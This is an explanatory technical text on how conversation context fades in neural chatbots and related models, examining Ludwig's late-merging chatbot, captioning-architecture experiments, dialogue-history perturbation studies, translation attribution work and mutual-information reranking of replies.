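The model has two inputs of 50 positions each, one for the last two utterances of the conversation and one for the prefix. Zeros fill any unused positions. Ludwig's chat script, *conversation.py*, puts the zeros before the text and drops the earliest words of any context longer than 50 tokens. It also replaces any word outside the model's 7,000-word vocabulary with "something", so a rare place name can be lost before it reaches the network.

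The matrices X and Y represent the context and the prefix, with one column per position and a single 1 in each column to mark the word. The model first looks up the embeddings:

E_c = W_e X

E_a = W_e Y

W_e holds 100 numbers for each word in the vocabulary. The two inputs use the same embeddings, whereas a translation system needs separate ones for its two languages. The embeddings start from GloVe, a published set of word vectors, and training then adjusts them.

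Two LSTMs of the same size, with separate weights, read the results:

e_c = Γ_c(E_c)

e_a = Γ_a(E_a)

Γ_c is the context LSTM and Γ_a the prefix LSTM. Each produces 300 numbers, and e_c is the context vector. The model then joins the two lists and passes them through two ordinary layers:

e = [e_c, e_a]

u = relu(W_1 e + b_1)

p = softmax(W_2 u + b_2)

The relu function replaces negative numbers with 0. The list u has 3,500 entries in the released code, and p holds one probability for each of the 7,000 words. The program decodes greedily, adding the most probable word to the prefix and running the model again.

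One message in Ludwig's evaluation was "Are you going to the school today?", and the model replied "no , i am not . i am going to the bank ." The example below shows the first two decoding steps, using invented probabilities and omitting the earlier utterance.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the context LSTM | the message | the message |
| Context vector e_c | 300 numbers | the same 300 numbers |
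| Input to the prefix LSTM | start marker | start marker, "no" |
| Prefix vector e_a | 300 numbers | 300 new numbers |
| Most probable word | "no" (0.70) | "," (0.90) |
| Probability of the reply so far | 0.70 | 0.63 |

At each step, the prefix LSTM reads the whole prefix again from the start marker instead of carrying its state over from the previous step. This gives the same result but takes more computation. Generation ends when the end marker is the most probable word. The actual reply has 13 tokens, and its printed probability after ordinary training was 0.168, or about 0.87 per token.

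### The path that bypasses the decoder's gates

Ludwig writes the probability of a reply as

p(y | x) = ∏ p(y_i | f(y_1, …, y_(i−1)), g(x))

where f is the prefix LSTM and g the context LSTM. Here g(x) stands outside f, not in the innermost bracket as it does with initial-state conditioning, so the number of words already written makes no difference to it.

The weights W_1 can be split into a part A that multiplies the context vector and a part B that multiplies the prefix vector:

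u = relu(A e_c + B e_a + b_1)

A e_c is the same list of 3,500 numbers throughout the reply. The prefix LSTM's forget gates act only on e_a, so even if they cleared everything the LSTM had stored, all of A e_c would still reach the next layer.

The prefix can still block the context's effect for one word. In components where B e_a is strongly negative, relu outputs 0 whatever the context contributes. The context can affect the next word, because e_a changes while A e_c stays the same. But training can still leave A with little effect on the probabilities, so the design doesn't guarantee that the model uses the conversation.

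The context LSTM also has gates, which can erase information before it produces the context vector e_c. In a context of 20 tokens, the LSTM makes 19 more updates after reading the first token, and a forget gate of 0.9 would leave about 14 percent of what it first stored for that token. The older of the two utterances comes first, so it fades most. The whole context also has to fit into 300 numbers, compared with 1,000 in the translation network that did poorly on long sentences. Late merging therefore removes the erasure that Ludwig describes in the decoder but leaves any erasure in the encoder, which also affects a standard chatbot.

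The arrangement may also make training easier by reducing the problem of vanishing gradients, as Ludwig argues in the guide to the released code, *Seq2seq Chatbot for Keras* (2017). Training sends a correction backwards through the network to work out how to change each weight, and the correction tends to shrink at every recurrent step. In a standard model the two LSTMs run in series, so a correction from the tenth word of the reply has to go back through about ten decoder steps before it reaches the encoder. In Ludwig's model the LSTMs run in parallel, so the correction from every word reaches the context LSTM through just two ordinary layers. Ludwig believes this is one reason the model behaves better in training than a standard one, but gives no measurements of the gradients.

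### Adversarial training

Ludwig's experiment compares two ways of training this model. One is ordinary likelihood training with teacher forcing. The other adds adversarial training, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the chatbot's output from human text while the chatbot learns to fool it.

Earlier work on adversarial chatbots scored whole replies and trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning. Ludwig's discriminator scores one token at a time. It uses one LSTM for the context and another for the prefix, and it outputs a number between 0 (a machine's token) and 1 (a human's). To train the chatbot, Ludwig joins the two networks into one, so backpropagation can carry the error from the discriminator's output directly to the chatbot's weights.

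In each round of training, the program picks a line from the human dialogues and has the chatbot answer it, then answer its own answer. The two answers form a machine-made pair of message and reply, and the program makes 7,900 of these pairs. It trains the discriminator on them and on the human pairs for 15 epochs, or passes through the data. The program then freezes the discriminator and trains the chatbot for one epoch to make the discriminator output 1 for the machine-made replies. Finally, it trains the chatbot for one epoch on the human dialogues with teacher forcing, so that the chatbot doesn't forget them. The next round starts with new pairs.

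The self-made messages do not occur in the human dialogues. Ludwig used them to teach the chatbot to answer messages it had never seen, and reports that the method helped with questions unrelated to the training data.

### The vote

Ludwig trained both versions on dialogues from online English courses, chosen for their correct language, range of themes and teaching format. People then chatted with the trained models, and 25 volunteers read ten of these conversations, which averaged 24 lines. Each version gave one reply to each human line, and the volunteers could mark the better reply or leave both unmarked as a tie.

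| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 252 (31%) | 570 (69%) |
| Pairs of replies won on votes | 26 (30%) | 61 (70%) |
| Pairs won on the discriminator's score | 35 (38%) | 57 (62%) |

If all 87 pairs decided by votes had been coin tosses, a split at least as uneven as 61 to 26 would happen less than once in a thousand times. That somewhat overstates the certainty, because replies within one conversation aren't independent and each method produced only one trained network. The 25 volunteers could have cast 2,175 votes on those 87 pairs alone but cast only 822 in total, so the typical volunteer saw no winner in most pairs.

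The discriminator's scores are weaker evidence, because the adversarial version was trained to raise them. Multiplying the discriminator's outputs for all the tokens in a reply favoured short replies, for the same reason that multiplying word probabilities does, so Ludwig took the geometric mean, which corrects for length. The Jaccard index between the discriminator's winners and the volunteers' then rose from 0.41 to 0.58. This index measures the overlap between two sets and is 1 when they are identical.

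The vote cannot show whether late merging prevents generic replies, because both versions had the same architecture and neither was compared with a standard encoder-decoder model. The volunteers also chose the better reply, not the less generic one. Elsewhere in the paper, Ludwig says that generic replies are "not observed" in the new model, but without giving a count.

*Seq2seq Chatbot for Keras* contains the only comparison with a standard model, and it is informal. Ludwig writes that the new model, trained on about 8,000 pairs, "seems as convincing" as a standard one trained on about 300,000 examples from film scripts. This comparison is about how much data the model needs, and the two models learned from different material. It doesn't show that the new model's replies are less generic.

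### The printed conversations

Ludwig prints 15 of the human lines from the evaluation form, each with both versions' replies. Some of these replies contradict the remark. After the user said "No, I will eat in the coffee shop", the ordinarily trained version replied "that is nice .", which would fit almost any news. Other replies, such as "i know . it is ." from the adversarial version, are hardly more specific. When the user said "Nothing", both versions asked how the user knew.

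More often the replies are specific and irrelevant. The ordinary version answered "I am ready, and you?" with "i am an extra large ." and a request to pay a bill with a question about television. The reply to the user's offer to wait in the coffee shop was better, "that sounds like a fair restaurant ." The adversarial version made similar mistakes. When asked for a favour, it replied "no , i have not to find out ." Such irrelevant replies would still score well on distinct-n and word rarity.

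A few replies do follow the conversation. The user's "Me too." contains no topic, yet the adversarial version answered that there was a two o'clock appointment "to see the one on main street". The model's previous line had been about looking for an apartment, so the topic apparently came from the earlier of the two utterances in the context. The reply was still on that topic at its thirteenth word. One would hope for this behaviour from a context vector that stays available, although a decoder could also have stayed on topic by following the words it had already generated.

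In these samples the adversarial version's replies average about 6 words, compared with 7 for the ordinary version. Several are open questions that would fit many messages, such as "what are you going to do ?" and "what do you need to do ?" The person who filled in the printed form marked both of these as the better reply. That person preferred the adversarial version in seven pairs and the ordinary one in three, and left five unmarked. Readers may prefer vaguer replies that fit the message to specific ones that don't.

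The human lines also tend to follow from the adversarial version's replies. For example, after that version asked about food, the user said no and mentioned the coffee shop, while the ordinary version had just advised against hurrying in hot weather. Ludwig does not explain how the program built the context for each version. If each version's context included its own previous reply, the ordinary version was often responding to a user who had answered the adversarial version instead.

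### An empty reply with a probability of 1

The oddest reply comes from the ordinary version, which answers "See you later then." with "i do not want to talk about it ." The stated probability is 1.000000, while none of that version's other 14 replies reaches 0.44. Taken literally, this means the network had become completely certain of a generic sentence.

The code suggests that the sentence "i do not want to talk about it ." came from the script rather than the network. It is a fixed string in *conversation.py*, which the script prints when a reply contains no words. The script's probability counter starts at 1 and stops when the end marker appears, without including the marker's own probability. If the network outputs the end marker first, the counter stays at 1. The evaluation used a script that ran two models side by side and may have differed in details, but an empty reply would explain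 both the sentence and the number.

If so, the decoder had the whole context vector when it chose the first token of the empty reply, and none of its gates can have erased the conversation. We can't infer from one incident how often the model did this, but the incident does show why a chatbot's printed text isn't always its network's output.

The same script also replaces common first names in the network's output with the name the user has typed in. This is why the adversarial version could say goodbye with "bye , Giovana .", which looks unusually personal. The network only had to produce a farewell followed by some name from its training dialogues.

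### Memorised replies

The training figures give further evidence about the specific but irrelevant replies. Ludwig reports that 100 epochs on the 8,000 pairs brought the average penalty per token down to 0.0318, a perplexity of about 1.03. The network could therefore predict nearly every next token of its training replies. Human conversation is not that predictable, so the network must have largely memorised its data.

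The model had ample room for this. With the sizes in the released code, it has about 28 million adjustable weights, 24.5 million of them in the last layer. Ludwig's training script, *train_bot.py*, turns each reply into one example per token, with the true preceding tokens as input, so the 13-token reply about the bank would give 14 examples, including one for the end marker. The script defines two common safeguards against memorising, dropout and early stopping, but applies neither. It sets 100 pairs aside and prints the network's reply to one of them after each epoch, but it never calculates a penalty on them, so it is unknown how well the network predicts new dialogue.

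The reply about the appointment on Main Street looks like a memorised line. The adversarial version gave it a probability of 0.96, or about 0.997 per token, although many different replies could follow "Me too." The reply "i am an extra large ." sounds like a line from a course dialogue set in a clothes shop. If both were memorised, they are specific because the lines in the course were specific, whether or not they suited the user's message.

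Memorising would keep generic replies rare even without late merging. A network that has memorised one reply for each context gives that reply nearly all the probability instead of dividing it among many specific replies, so a stock phrase is unlikely to be the most probable. Csaky and colleagues' overtrained chatbot likewise gave longer replies with rarer words. The course dialogues may also contain few stock replies, since their writers wanted to teach vocabulary.

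Training a standard encoder-decoder model on the same 8,000 pairs for just as long would help separate these causes. If it also gave specific, irrelevant replies, the architecture would explain little of the difference from earlier chatbots. Ludwig's observation is compatible with the erasure argument, but equally compatible with the network having memorized a small, varied data set.

### How much of the conversation to include

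Ludwig settled on two past utterances in the context as a compromise. He found that the chatbot lost track of the context when given only the latest one, and that with more than two it could not change the subject when the user did. Ludwig gives no figures for this, but a chatbot that stays on an old topic must be making some use of the old utterances.

A fixed vector can't solve the problem because it gives every word of the reply the same mixture of old and new topics, whereas attention could vary the mixture from word to word. Ludwig proposes a separate program that would detect a change of subject and choose the number of utterances to use accordingly. Ludwig also proposes an encoder with one LSTM for words and another for utterances.

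Ludwig's released chat script uses a cruder rule, adding the chatbot's previous reply to the context only if that reply had a probability above 0.2. Otherwise, the network gets only the user's latest message. This presumably keeps doubtful replies from making later ones worse. But 11 of the 15 printed replies from the ordinary version fall below the threshold, so with that version the rule would often leave the network with a single utterance, which Ludwig had found to be too little context.

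### Later use of the code

Ludwig published the code in July 2017, four months before the paper, and last updated it in February 2019. By late 2024 it had 331 stars on GitHub, and other users had made 98 copies. The open reports on the project's Issues page, from 2018 and 2019, are mostly about getting the programs to run or training them on new data. One requests an attention mechanism, and none includes a comparison with a standard decoder.

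Ludwig also suggests using the model for other tasks, such as summarising text, and points to a tutorial with a similar design. No replication of the vote or of the observation about generic replies appears to have been published. The copies show that people tried the program, but not that anyone tested the claim about its architecture.

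## Tests of whether context fades and whether feeding it at every step helps

A fair test of Ludwig's explanation needs networks that differ only in where the context enters. The closest comparison comes from image captioning, in which a network generates a sentence describing a photograph. In *Where to put the Image in an Image Caption Generator*, Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri (2018) built four versions of one captioning network. In each version, a ready-made object-recognition network turns the photograph into 4,096 numbers. A learned layer compresses these into a shorter image vector, which corresponds to a chatbot's context vector. A GRU reads the caption written so far, and an output layer predicts the next word.

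| Design | Where the image vector enters |
|---|---|
| Starting state | It sets the GRU's state before the first word |
| First input | The GRU reads it once, as if it were the first word |
| Every input | It enters the GRU together with each word |
| Late merging | It joins the GRU's output just before the output layer |

The starting-state design is initial-state conditioning. Supplying the image with every input resembles Sordoni and colleagues' repeated vector, and late merging is Ludwig's arrangement without the extra layer before the softmax. Tanti and colleagues tuned each design's settings separately, then trained it three times on each of three collections of captioned photographs. The largest, MSCOCO, has about 83,000 photographs for training and 5,000 for testing.

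### Swapping the photograph

To measure how much of the photograph survives, Tanti and colleagues gave a trained network a photograph and fed in its human-written caption one word at a time. After each word they recorded m_t, the list of numbers from which the output layer predicts the next word. They then repeated the process with the same caption and a randomly chosen photograph, which gave a second list, m′_t. The words are the same in both runs, so any difference between the lists comes from the photograph. Its average size over the n entries is

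d_t = (1/n) Σ_k |m_t,k − m′_t,k|

If d_t shrinks as the caption goes on, the network is losing information about the photograph. Testing Ludwig's argument would require putting the same prefix after different messages and comparing the probabilities of the next word. Measuring d_t is nearly the same test, but it compares internal numbers instead of those probabilities.

Tanti and colleagues ran the test on 20-word captions, with 100 random photographs for each. When the image was the starting state or the first input, the difference fell through the caption. When the image came with every input, the difference was larger and fluctuated, but also tended to fall. With late merging, the difference was largest and did not change.

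Late merging had to produce a flat line. The GRU never receives the photograph, so its part of the list is identical in both runs, and the rest is the image vector, which stays the same from word to word. A network that had learned to ignore the image would produce an equally flat line. The line's height is also hard to compare with the others, because the candidate values a GRU writes into its state lie between −1 and 1, while the image vector has no such limit. The fall in the starting-state design is more informative, because it shows that a trained GRU does lose much of its starting content over 20 words, as the gate equations allow.

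### Copied captions

"A group of people sitting on a bench" fits many photographs, and captions like it are the nearest equivalent of a generic reply. Tanti and colleagues counted how many of each network's captions appeared word for word in the training data. They also measured the share of the known vocabulary that each network used, and scored the captions with CIDEr, a word-overlap measure designed for captioning that gives rarer phrases more weight. The results for MSCOCO were as follows:

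| Design | CIDEr | Copied captions | Vocabulary used | Beam width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.818 | 51.9% | 7.3% | 3 |
| First input | 0.807 | 51.9% | 6.6% | 3 |
| Every input | 0.774 | 62.7% | 5.0% | 5 |
| Late merging | 0.791 | 40.9% | 7.9% | 3 |
| Human captions | | 7.1% | 34.9% | |

Late merging copied least, and its captions overlapped with the human ones almost as much as the starting-state design's did. It needed a GRU state of only 128 numbers, against the starting-state design's 512, presumably because the state has to hold only the words.

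These figures do not show that every-step conditioning helps in general. The design that supplied the image with every input copied more than the one that supplied it once. Copying fell only when the image stayed out of the recurrent network. *What is the Role of Recurrent Neural Networks (RNNs)* (Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri, 2017) had earlier compared late merging with the every-input design in LSTMs on the two smaller collections. With layers of 128 numbers and the smallest vocabulary, late merging scored 0.460 on CIDEr against 0.431, and used 14.7 percent of the vocabulary against 10.6 percent. With layers of 512 numbers, the every-input design scored slightly higher on CIDEr, 0.464 against 0.452, but still used fewer distinct words.

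### A fuller search changes the ranking

Tanti (2019), in *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models*, repeated the comparison with a more thorough search for settings, trying 96 combinations for each design and letting layer sizes differ from one another wherever the design allowed it. Tanti then trained each design five times. Five people also marked captions for 200 of the MSCOCO test photographs as accurate or not.

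| Design | CIDEr | Unique captions | Vocabulary used | Judged accurate | Beam width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.790 | 43.6% | 7.6% | 33.7% | 3 |
| First input | 0.739 | 28.9% | 5.1% | 29.4% | 5 |
| Every input | 0.806 | 54.2% | 8.4% | 27.4% | 2 |
| Late merging | 0.764 | 46.9% | 7.3% | 27.7% | 5 |
| Human captions | | 99.8% | 37.2% | 87.1% | |

The every-input design went from the least varied captions to the most varied. Tanti attributes such changes to the settings, and warns that small differences in them can change performance substantially. In the search, late merging scored 0.0838 with its best settings and 0.0816 with its fifth best, while the starting-state design scored 0.0832 with its best. The choice of settings therefore mattered more than the choice between these two designs.

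Beam width, rather than where the image enters, probably explains part of the reversal. The every-input design had the widest beam of the four in the first study and the narrowest in the thesis, and Li and colleagues had found that wider beams make generated dialogue less varied. The comparison between late merging and the starting state is safer. Both used a beam of three in the first study, and in the thesis late merging produced slightly more unique captions (47 percent against 44) despite its wider beam. The every-input design reached 54 percent, which still closes less than a fifth of the gap between the starting-state design and people.

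The thesis does not confirm the earlier copying figures. It reports that none of the four designs copied captions from the training data. But its figure for human captions is also zero, while the first study found 7.1 percent. Both studies took their human captions from the same test photographs, so the method of counting probably changed.

Tanti rates the starting-state design the best. It had the lowest perplexity on MSCOCO, at 10.5 compared with 12.8 for late merging, and it was the best at picking the right photograph for a caption. The human judges also found its captions accurate most often. Tanti acknowledges that, with only 200 photographs, its lead of four to six points could be due to chance, but the judgements provide no evidence that supplying the image at every step made captions more accurate.

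### The photograph's influence on each word

Tanti also refined the swapping test by using, in the second run, a photograph whose captions shared no nouns with the original's and whose image vector was as different as possible, instead of a random one. Tanti measured the effect on the vector before the output layer and on the probabilities of the next word, using human-written captions of two lengths from each collection (7 and 15 words for MSCOCO).

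The results before the output layer resembled those of the first study. In the designs that put the image into the GRU, the image's influence tended to fade towards the end of the caption. Late merging kept a large and fairly steady difference between the two runs, even though 46 percent of the list in that design consists of the GRU's numbers, which are the same in both runs.

The photograph's influence on the probabilities, by contrast, rose and fell in much the same pattern in all four designs. It was strongest at the second word and the last word, which are usually nouns, and weak where the earlier words already determined the next one, as with "a" after "in". The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure intended for comparing probability distributions, did show a difference between the designs at the last noun. The photograph's influence there was greatest with late merging, followed by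 supplying the image with every input, then in the starting state, then with the first input only. As the caption went on, the gap widened between the two designs that supply the image repeatedly and the two that supply it only once.

This comparison separates two causes of fading that are hard to tell apart in an ordinary chatbot. In late merging, no decoder gate can act on the image, so any drop in the image's influence on the probabilities must come from the later layers relying on the prefix. The starting-state design shows the same rises and falls plus an additional loss, and Ludwig's argument predicts that additional loss.

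Yet people most often judged captions accurate when they came from the design with this additional loss. Tanti suggests that captions may be too short for the loss to matter, or that their last words are predictable enough without the image. The networks' MSCOCO captions averaged about nine words, longer than many of the chatbot replies that Ludwig and others complained about.

A second measure in the thesis gives a different ranking. It is the gradient of the most probable word's probability with respect to the image vector, which indicates how much a tiny change to the image would alter that probability. The starting-state design was the most sensitive to the image by this measure. Tanti explains this by the GRU's formula, which carries the starting state into later states by multiplication with the gates alone, while every other input first passes through tanh, which limits its size. Both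 rankings can be right, because a tiny change to the image can affect a design differently from replacing the whole photograph. Sensitivity also fell towards the end of the caption, more steeply in the starting-state design than in late merging.

### What carries over from captions to chat

The decoders in these experiments work like a chatbot's, so the extra fading in the starting-state design should occur in dialogue too, though how much it matters there is less certain. A photograph narrows down its caption far more than a message narrows down its reply, since people describing the same picture mostly name the same objects. Captions also have no stock answer as common as "I don't know", so we cannot tell from these experiments whether conditioning every step would suppress one.

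Tanti's captioning experiments also don't test Ludwig's argument that late merging makes the context encoder easier to train. Their object-recognition network was already trained and stayed fixed, so the only part of the encoder left to train was the layer that compressed its output. A chatbot's encoder has to learn to encode the message from scratch, so where the context vector enters the decoder might matter more.

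### Disturbing a chatbot's conversation

*Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019) tested three kinds of encoder-decoder chatbot, which were LSTMs without attention, LSTMs with attention, and a small transformer. Sankar and colleagues trained the models on intact conversations, then damaged the conversations in ten ways at test time and measured how much worse each model predicted the true reply. Wei and colleagues had instead shuffled their training data.

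The table shows the main results for DailyDialog, the collection of everyday conversations that Csaky and colleagues also used. The first row gives the perplexity with the conversation intact, and the other rows give the increase over that figure.

| Change to the conversation | LSTM | LSTM with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.90 | 29.65 | 28.73 |
| Only the latest utterance kept | +1.70 | +4.76 | +3.28 |
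| Latest utterance removed | +5.08 | +4.84 | +2.43 |
| First utterance removed | +0.13 | +0.32 | +0.27 |
| Utterances put in random order | +3.35 | +2.54 | +0.82 |
| Words shuffled within each utterance | +3.37 | +2.82 | +0.15 |
| All nouns removed | +1.06 | +2.22 | +2.60 |

Removing the latest utterance, which is the message the chatbot has to answer, raised the transformer's perplexity by only 8 percent and the LSTMs' by about 16 percent. On Persona Chat, a collection of conversations between strangers who each play an assigned character, the transformer's perplexity rose by 4 percent. These models therefore predicted the next word of a reply mostly from the rest of the conversation or from the reply's own earlier words.

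Attention increased the use of earlier turns. When only the latest utterance remained, the LSTM with attention lost nearly three times as much performance as the one without it. The transformer also lost more than the plain LSTM on this test, but shuffling the words barely affected it. Sankar and colleagues suggest that it treats an utterance as an unordered collection of words. Removing the nouns hurt it much more than shuffling did, so it was using the words themselves.

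A reply that stays the same when the words of the conversation are shuffled can still be a good one. In one example, a customer asks a shop assistant for a silk coat, and the assistant points out some handmade ones. The LSTM with attention replied "How much is it?", and gave the same reply when the words within every utterance were shuffled. That reply suits the conversation, and recognising that someone is shopping for clothes doesn't require grammar.

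An increase in perplexity is also an imperfect measure of lost information, because a damaged conversation differs from anything in the training data, and that difference may itself worsen the network's predictions. The plain LSTM did worse with the utterances in random order than with only the latest one kept, although random order keeps more of the text. Some of the apparent sensitivity of recurrent networks to word order may likewise be an effect of unfamiliar input.

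### When access leads to use

A decoder that can use the conversation at every word learns to do so only where this improves its predictions. Sankar and colleagues' other datasets show how much that depends on the task. In MutualFriends, two people compare facts about their friends until they find the friend they have in common, so the answer often depends on something said many turns earlier.

| Collection | LSTM | LSTM with attention |
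|---|---|---|
| Persona Chat | 43.24 | 42.90 |
| DailyDialog | 32.90 | 29.65 |
| MutualFriends | 14.17 | 10.60 |
| Restaurant booking | 1.28 | 1.06 |

These are perplexities on intact conversations, averaged over five training runs. Attention lowered perplexity by a quarter on MutualFriends, but on Persona Chat the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Deleting all but the latest utterance on MutualFriends raised the perplexity of the LSTM with attention by 32.13, to four times its original value, while the plain LSTM's rose by only 1.44. The LSTM with attention had learned to rely on earlier turns where they contained the answer. The plain LSTM largely had not, and it predicted replies worse even with the full conversation.

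This is good evidence that access to the conversation at every step can matter in dialogue, at least for recalling particular facts. It supports attention more directly than it supports a repeated context vector, because attention also gives the decoder a separate record of each word. All the models were small, with 128 numbers in each LSTM state, so a larger state might have kept more of the conversation.

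None of these figures measures how generic the replies were, because a model can get better at predicting human replies and still output the same stock sentence. In the earlier example of 1,000 people and their plans for the evening, "I don't know" had a probability of 0.03 and each specific reply had 0.001. Suppose the conversation rules out half the specific replies. A model that uses this information can double the probability of each remaining one to 0.002, which improves its perplexity considerably. But "I don't know" is still the most likely reply at 0.03, so the chatbot still outputs it.

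Conversely, a model that predicts human replies poorly may produce varied and specific text, as Ludwig's memorised replies seem to illustrate. Sankar and colleagues' results therefore show which parts of the conversation the models used to predict replies, but not whether using more of the conversation would have made their output less generic.

### How much of a translation comes from the source

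In translation, researchers have measured the influence of the input and the prefix on each word separately. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, studied a transformer that translates from English to French. They started from the score of the word the network ranked highest and traced it back through the layers, dividing it at each step among the numbers that had produced it. In the simplest layers the rule is

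R_i = Σ_j R_j · z_ij / Σ_k z_kj

where R_j is the share already assigned to unit j in the upper layer, and z_ij is what unit i in the layer below contributed to it, counting only positive contributions. If two inputs add 3 and 1 to a unit whose share is 0.4, they receive 0.3 and 0.1. The total stays the same at each layer. At the end, the shares of the source sentence and the prefix add up to 1.

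Voita and colleagues applied this method to 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The source's share fell steadily during the translation and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence marker. They consider the decline natural, because a longer prefix makes it clearer which source words to use next and requires more attention to fluency. A transformer has no forget gates, so a falling share is normal even when nothing is erased. The source's and prefix's shares add up to 1, so the source's share can also fall just because the prefix contributes more.

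They then gave the network the opening of an unrelated French sentence as its prefix. The source's share fell sharply at every position, even when the prefix was only one token long. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, found the same with another method of dividing up the influence. They inserted a marker for an unknown word into the prefix. In the cases where this turned an acceptable translation into fluent text almost unrelated to the source, the network largely ignored the source. A stock opening such as "I don't" also has little connection with the message, so a chatbot that starts with one might rely on its prefix in the same way, but neither group tested dialogue.

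With the architecture unchanged, differences in data and training considerably changed how much the decoder drew on the source relative to the prefix. Networks trained on more sentence pairs, up to 30 million, generally drew more on the source. Replacing a tenth of the prefix words with random ones during training also increased the source's share, as did training the network on its own translations instead of only on human ones.

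During training, the source's share fell at first, rose in a second stage, and then changed only slowly. This fits the earlier account of a decoder that first learns common word patterns and later learns how its output relates to the input. However, a chatbot has much less to gain from the second stage than a translation system does.

A large attention weight does not prove that a model is using what it attends to. The weights on the source must add up to 1 even when the source isn't needed to predict the next word. Ferrando and colleagues also found that their network often put much of this weight on the marker that ends the source sentence, even though the marker contributed almost nothing to the result. The more weight the marker received, the more the prefix determined the next word.

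### Losing sight of the picture

Current language models have far more training data than these networks, but they also write much longer texts, and many write pages of reasoning before they answer. Some of the clearest measurements of fading come from models that reason about images, because the image is a separate block of tokens whose influence researchers can track through the output.

*Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) reports that attention to the image drops markedly after about the first fifth of the output. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declines, while attention to the model's own text keeps rising. This pattern held on all four test sets and for every model compared. *Remember-R1*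 (2026) describes the same problem and uses reinforcement learning to address it.

Attention to the image declines partly because a longer sequence divides attention among more tokens, which also reduces attention to the early turns of a long dialogue. *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) applies this explanation to image tokens. But the attention does not spread evenly. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that when a model reasoned for longer, attention to the image fell while attention to the user's written instructions rose. The instructions were also further back in the context by then, so distance and length alone cannot explain the loss of attention to the image.

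Attention weights alone are weak evidence, and supplying the image again is a more useful test. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) did this at regular intervals during the reasoning. Attention to the image rose sharply each time, and the results were about 1.5 percent better than with ordinary reasoning. This is the closest present-day parallel to every-step conditioning, although the model had access to the original image throughout, so repeating it only put the same information nearer to the words being written. The modest gain suggests that the fading did some harm, but that most of the answers did not depend on repeating the image.

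### Instructions and earlier turns

Written instructions can also lose influence. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) tracks the average attention to the prompt in a model's last layer and finds that it declines during long outputs, even while the instruction is still relevant. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2024 experiments by Li and others in which models drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and later work in which models gradually returned to their default way of responding. The instruction then has less effect on the reply, though the default isn't necessarily generic in the sense of fitting any message.

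One way to test whether low attention is the cause is to increase it. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) adds a correction to the instruction's attention scores. The correction grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which offsets competition from the growing number of other tokens. The models followed instructions better and perplexity rose only slightly, but they also began to repeat the instructions in their output. In conversations of several turns, a constant boost of the same average size worked equally well, so the benefit came from giving the instruction more attention overall, not from correcting a decline over time.

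In *Drift No More?* (2025), language models played customers who had to keep to a goal over many turns. Their drift from the goal levelled off, and reminding them of it at the fourth and seventh turns reduced the drift. If a forget gate kept multiplying the original instruction by the same factor, the instruction's influence would instead fall towards zero.

Models can also do badly in conversation because they rely on their own early guesses. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared 15 models on tasks that the user either stated in full at once or revealed over several turns. Performance was 39 percent lower on average when the task was revealed over several turns. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a solution too early and then keep relying on it after the user supplied the rest.

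*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested this explanation on mathematical word problems by deleting the model's earlier replies from the conversation while keeping the user's messages. Performance partly recovered. In some cases the model had invented a detail in an early reply and carried it through to a wrong answer. Its own output had influenced what followed too much, much as an unrelated prefix had in Voita and colleagues' translation network.

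Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the losses to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it. They report that a method for closing this gap substantially reduced the losses in a range of models. On either explanation, the model still had the user's earlier messages when it went wrong, and it often gave a specific answer to a question it had misread.

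## Changing the training objective or the choice of words instead

Developers can also keep the same network and change how they train it or how the program picks a reply. The results give indirect evidence of how much the architecture matters. If a decoder that receives the context only once gives better answers when the program ranks its candidate replies differently, its gates must have kept at least some of the information those answers required.

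### Subtracting the prior probability

Li and colleagues proposed ranking replies by mutual information instead of probability. For a message x and a reply y, this compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Because p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y | x), the p(x) cancels out and leaves

log p(y | x) − log p(y)

The second term is the logarithm of the reply's prior probability. Li and colleagues gave it an adjustable weight λ:

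score = log p(y | x) − λ log p(y)

When λ is 0, the program looks for the most probable reply as usual. The table shows what happens at λ = 0.5, using invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Reply | Probability given the message | Prior probability | log p(y given x) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.03 | 0.02 | −3.51 | −1.55 |
| A specific reply | 0.001 | 0.00001 | −6.91 | −1.15 |

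The specific reply scores higher than "I don't know", although it is thirty times less probable given the message. The message makes the specific reply a hundred times more likely than usual, but "I don't know" only one and a half times. If λ were below about 0.45, "I don't know" would still score higher.

The subtraction favours rare sentences, and garbled ones are very rare. Li and colleagues found that the program chose ungrammatical sentences when the encoder-decoder model had not made them improbable enough. A λ below 1 should in theory guard against this, because it gives more weight to a sentence's probability given the message, which is also low for garbled sentences. Suppose the encoder-decoder model gives a garbled string a probability of 10^−9, and the language model that supplies p(y) gives it 10^−20. Its score would be +2.3, well above both replies in the table.

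Li and colleagues addressed this by subtracting the prior probability only for the first few words of the reply. They had noticed that the ungrammatical stretches came mostly near the end of long sentences, where the message influences the decoder less and the subtracted term dominates. Reducing the subtracted term gradually worked no better than dropping it after a fixed number of words. They also added a bonus for length.

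Another version of the score avoids the fluency problem. By Bayes' theorem, the same quantity equals

(1 − λ) log p(y | x) + λ log p(x | y)

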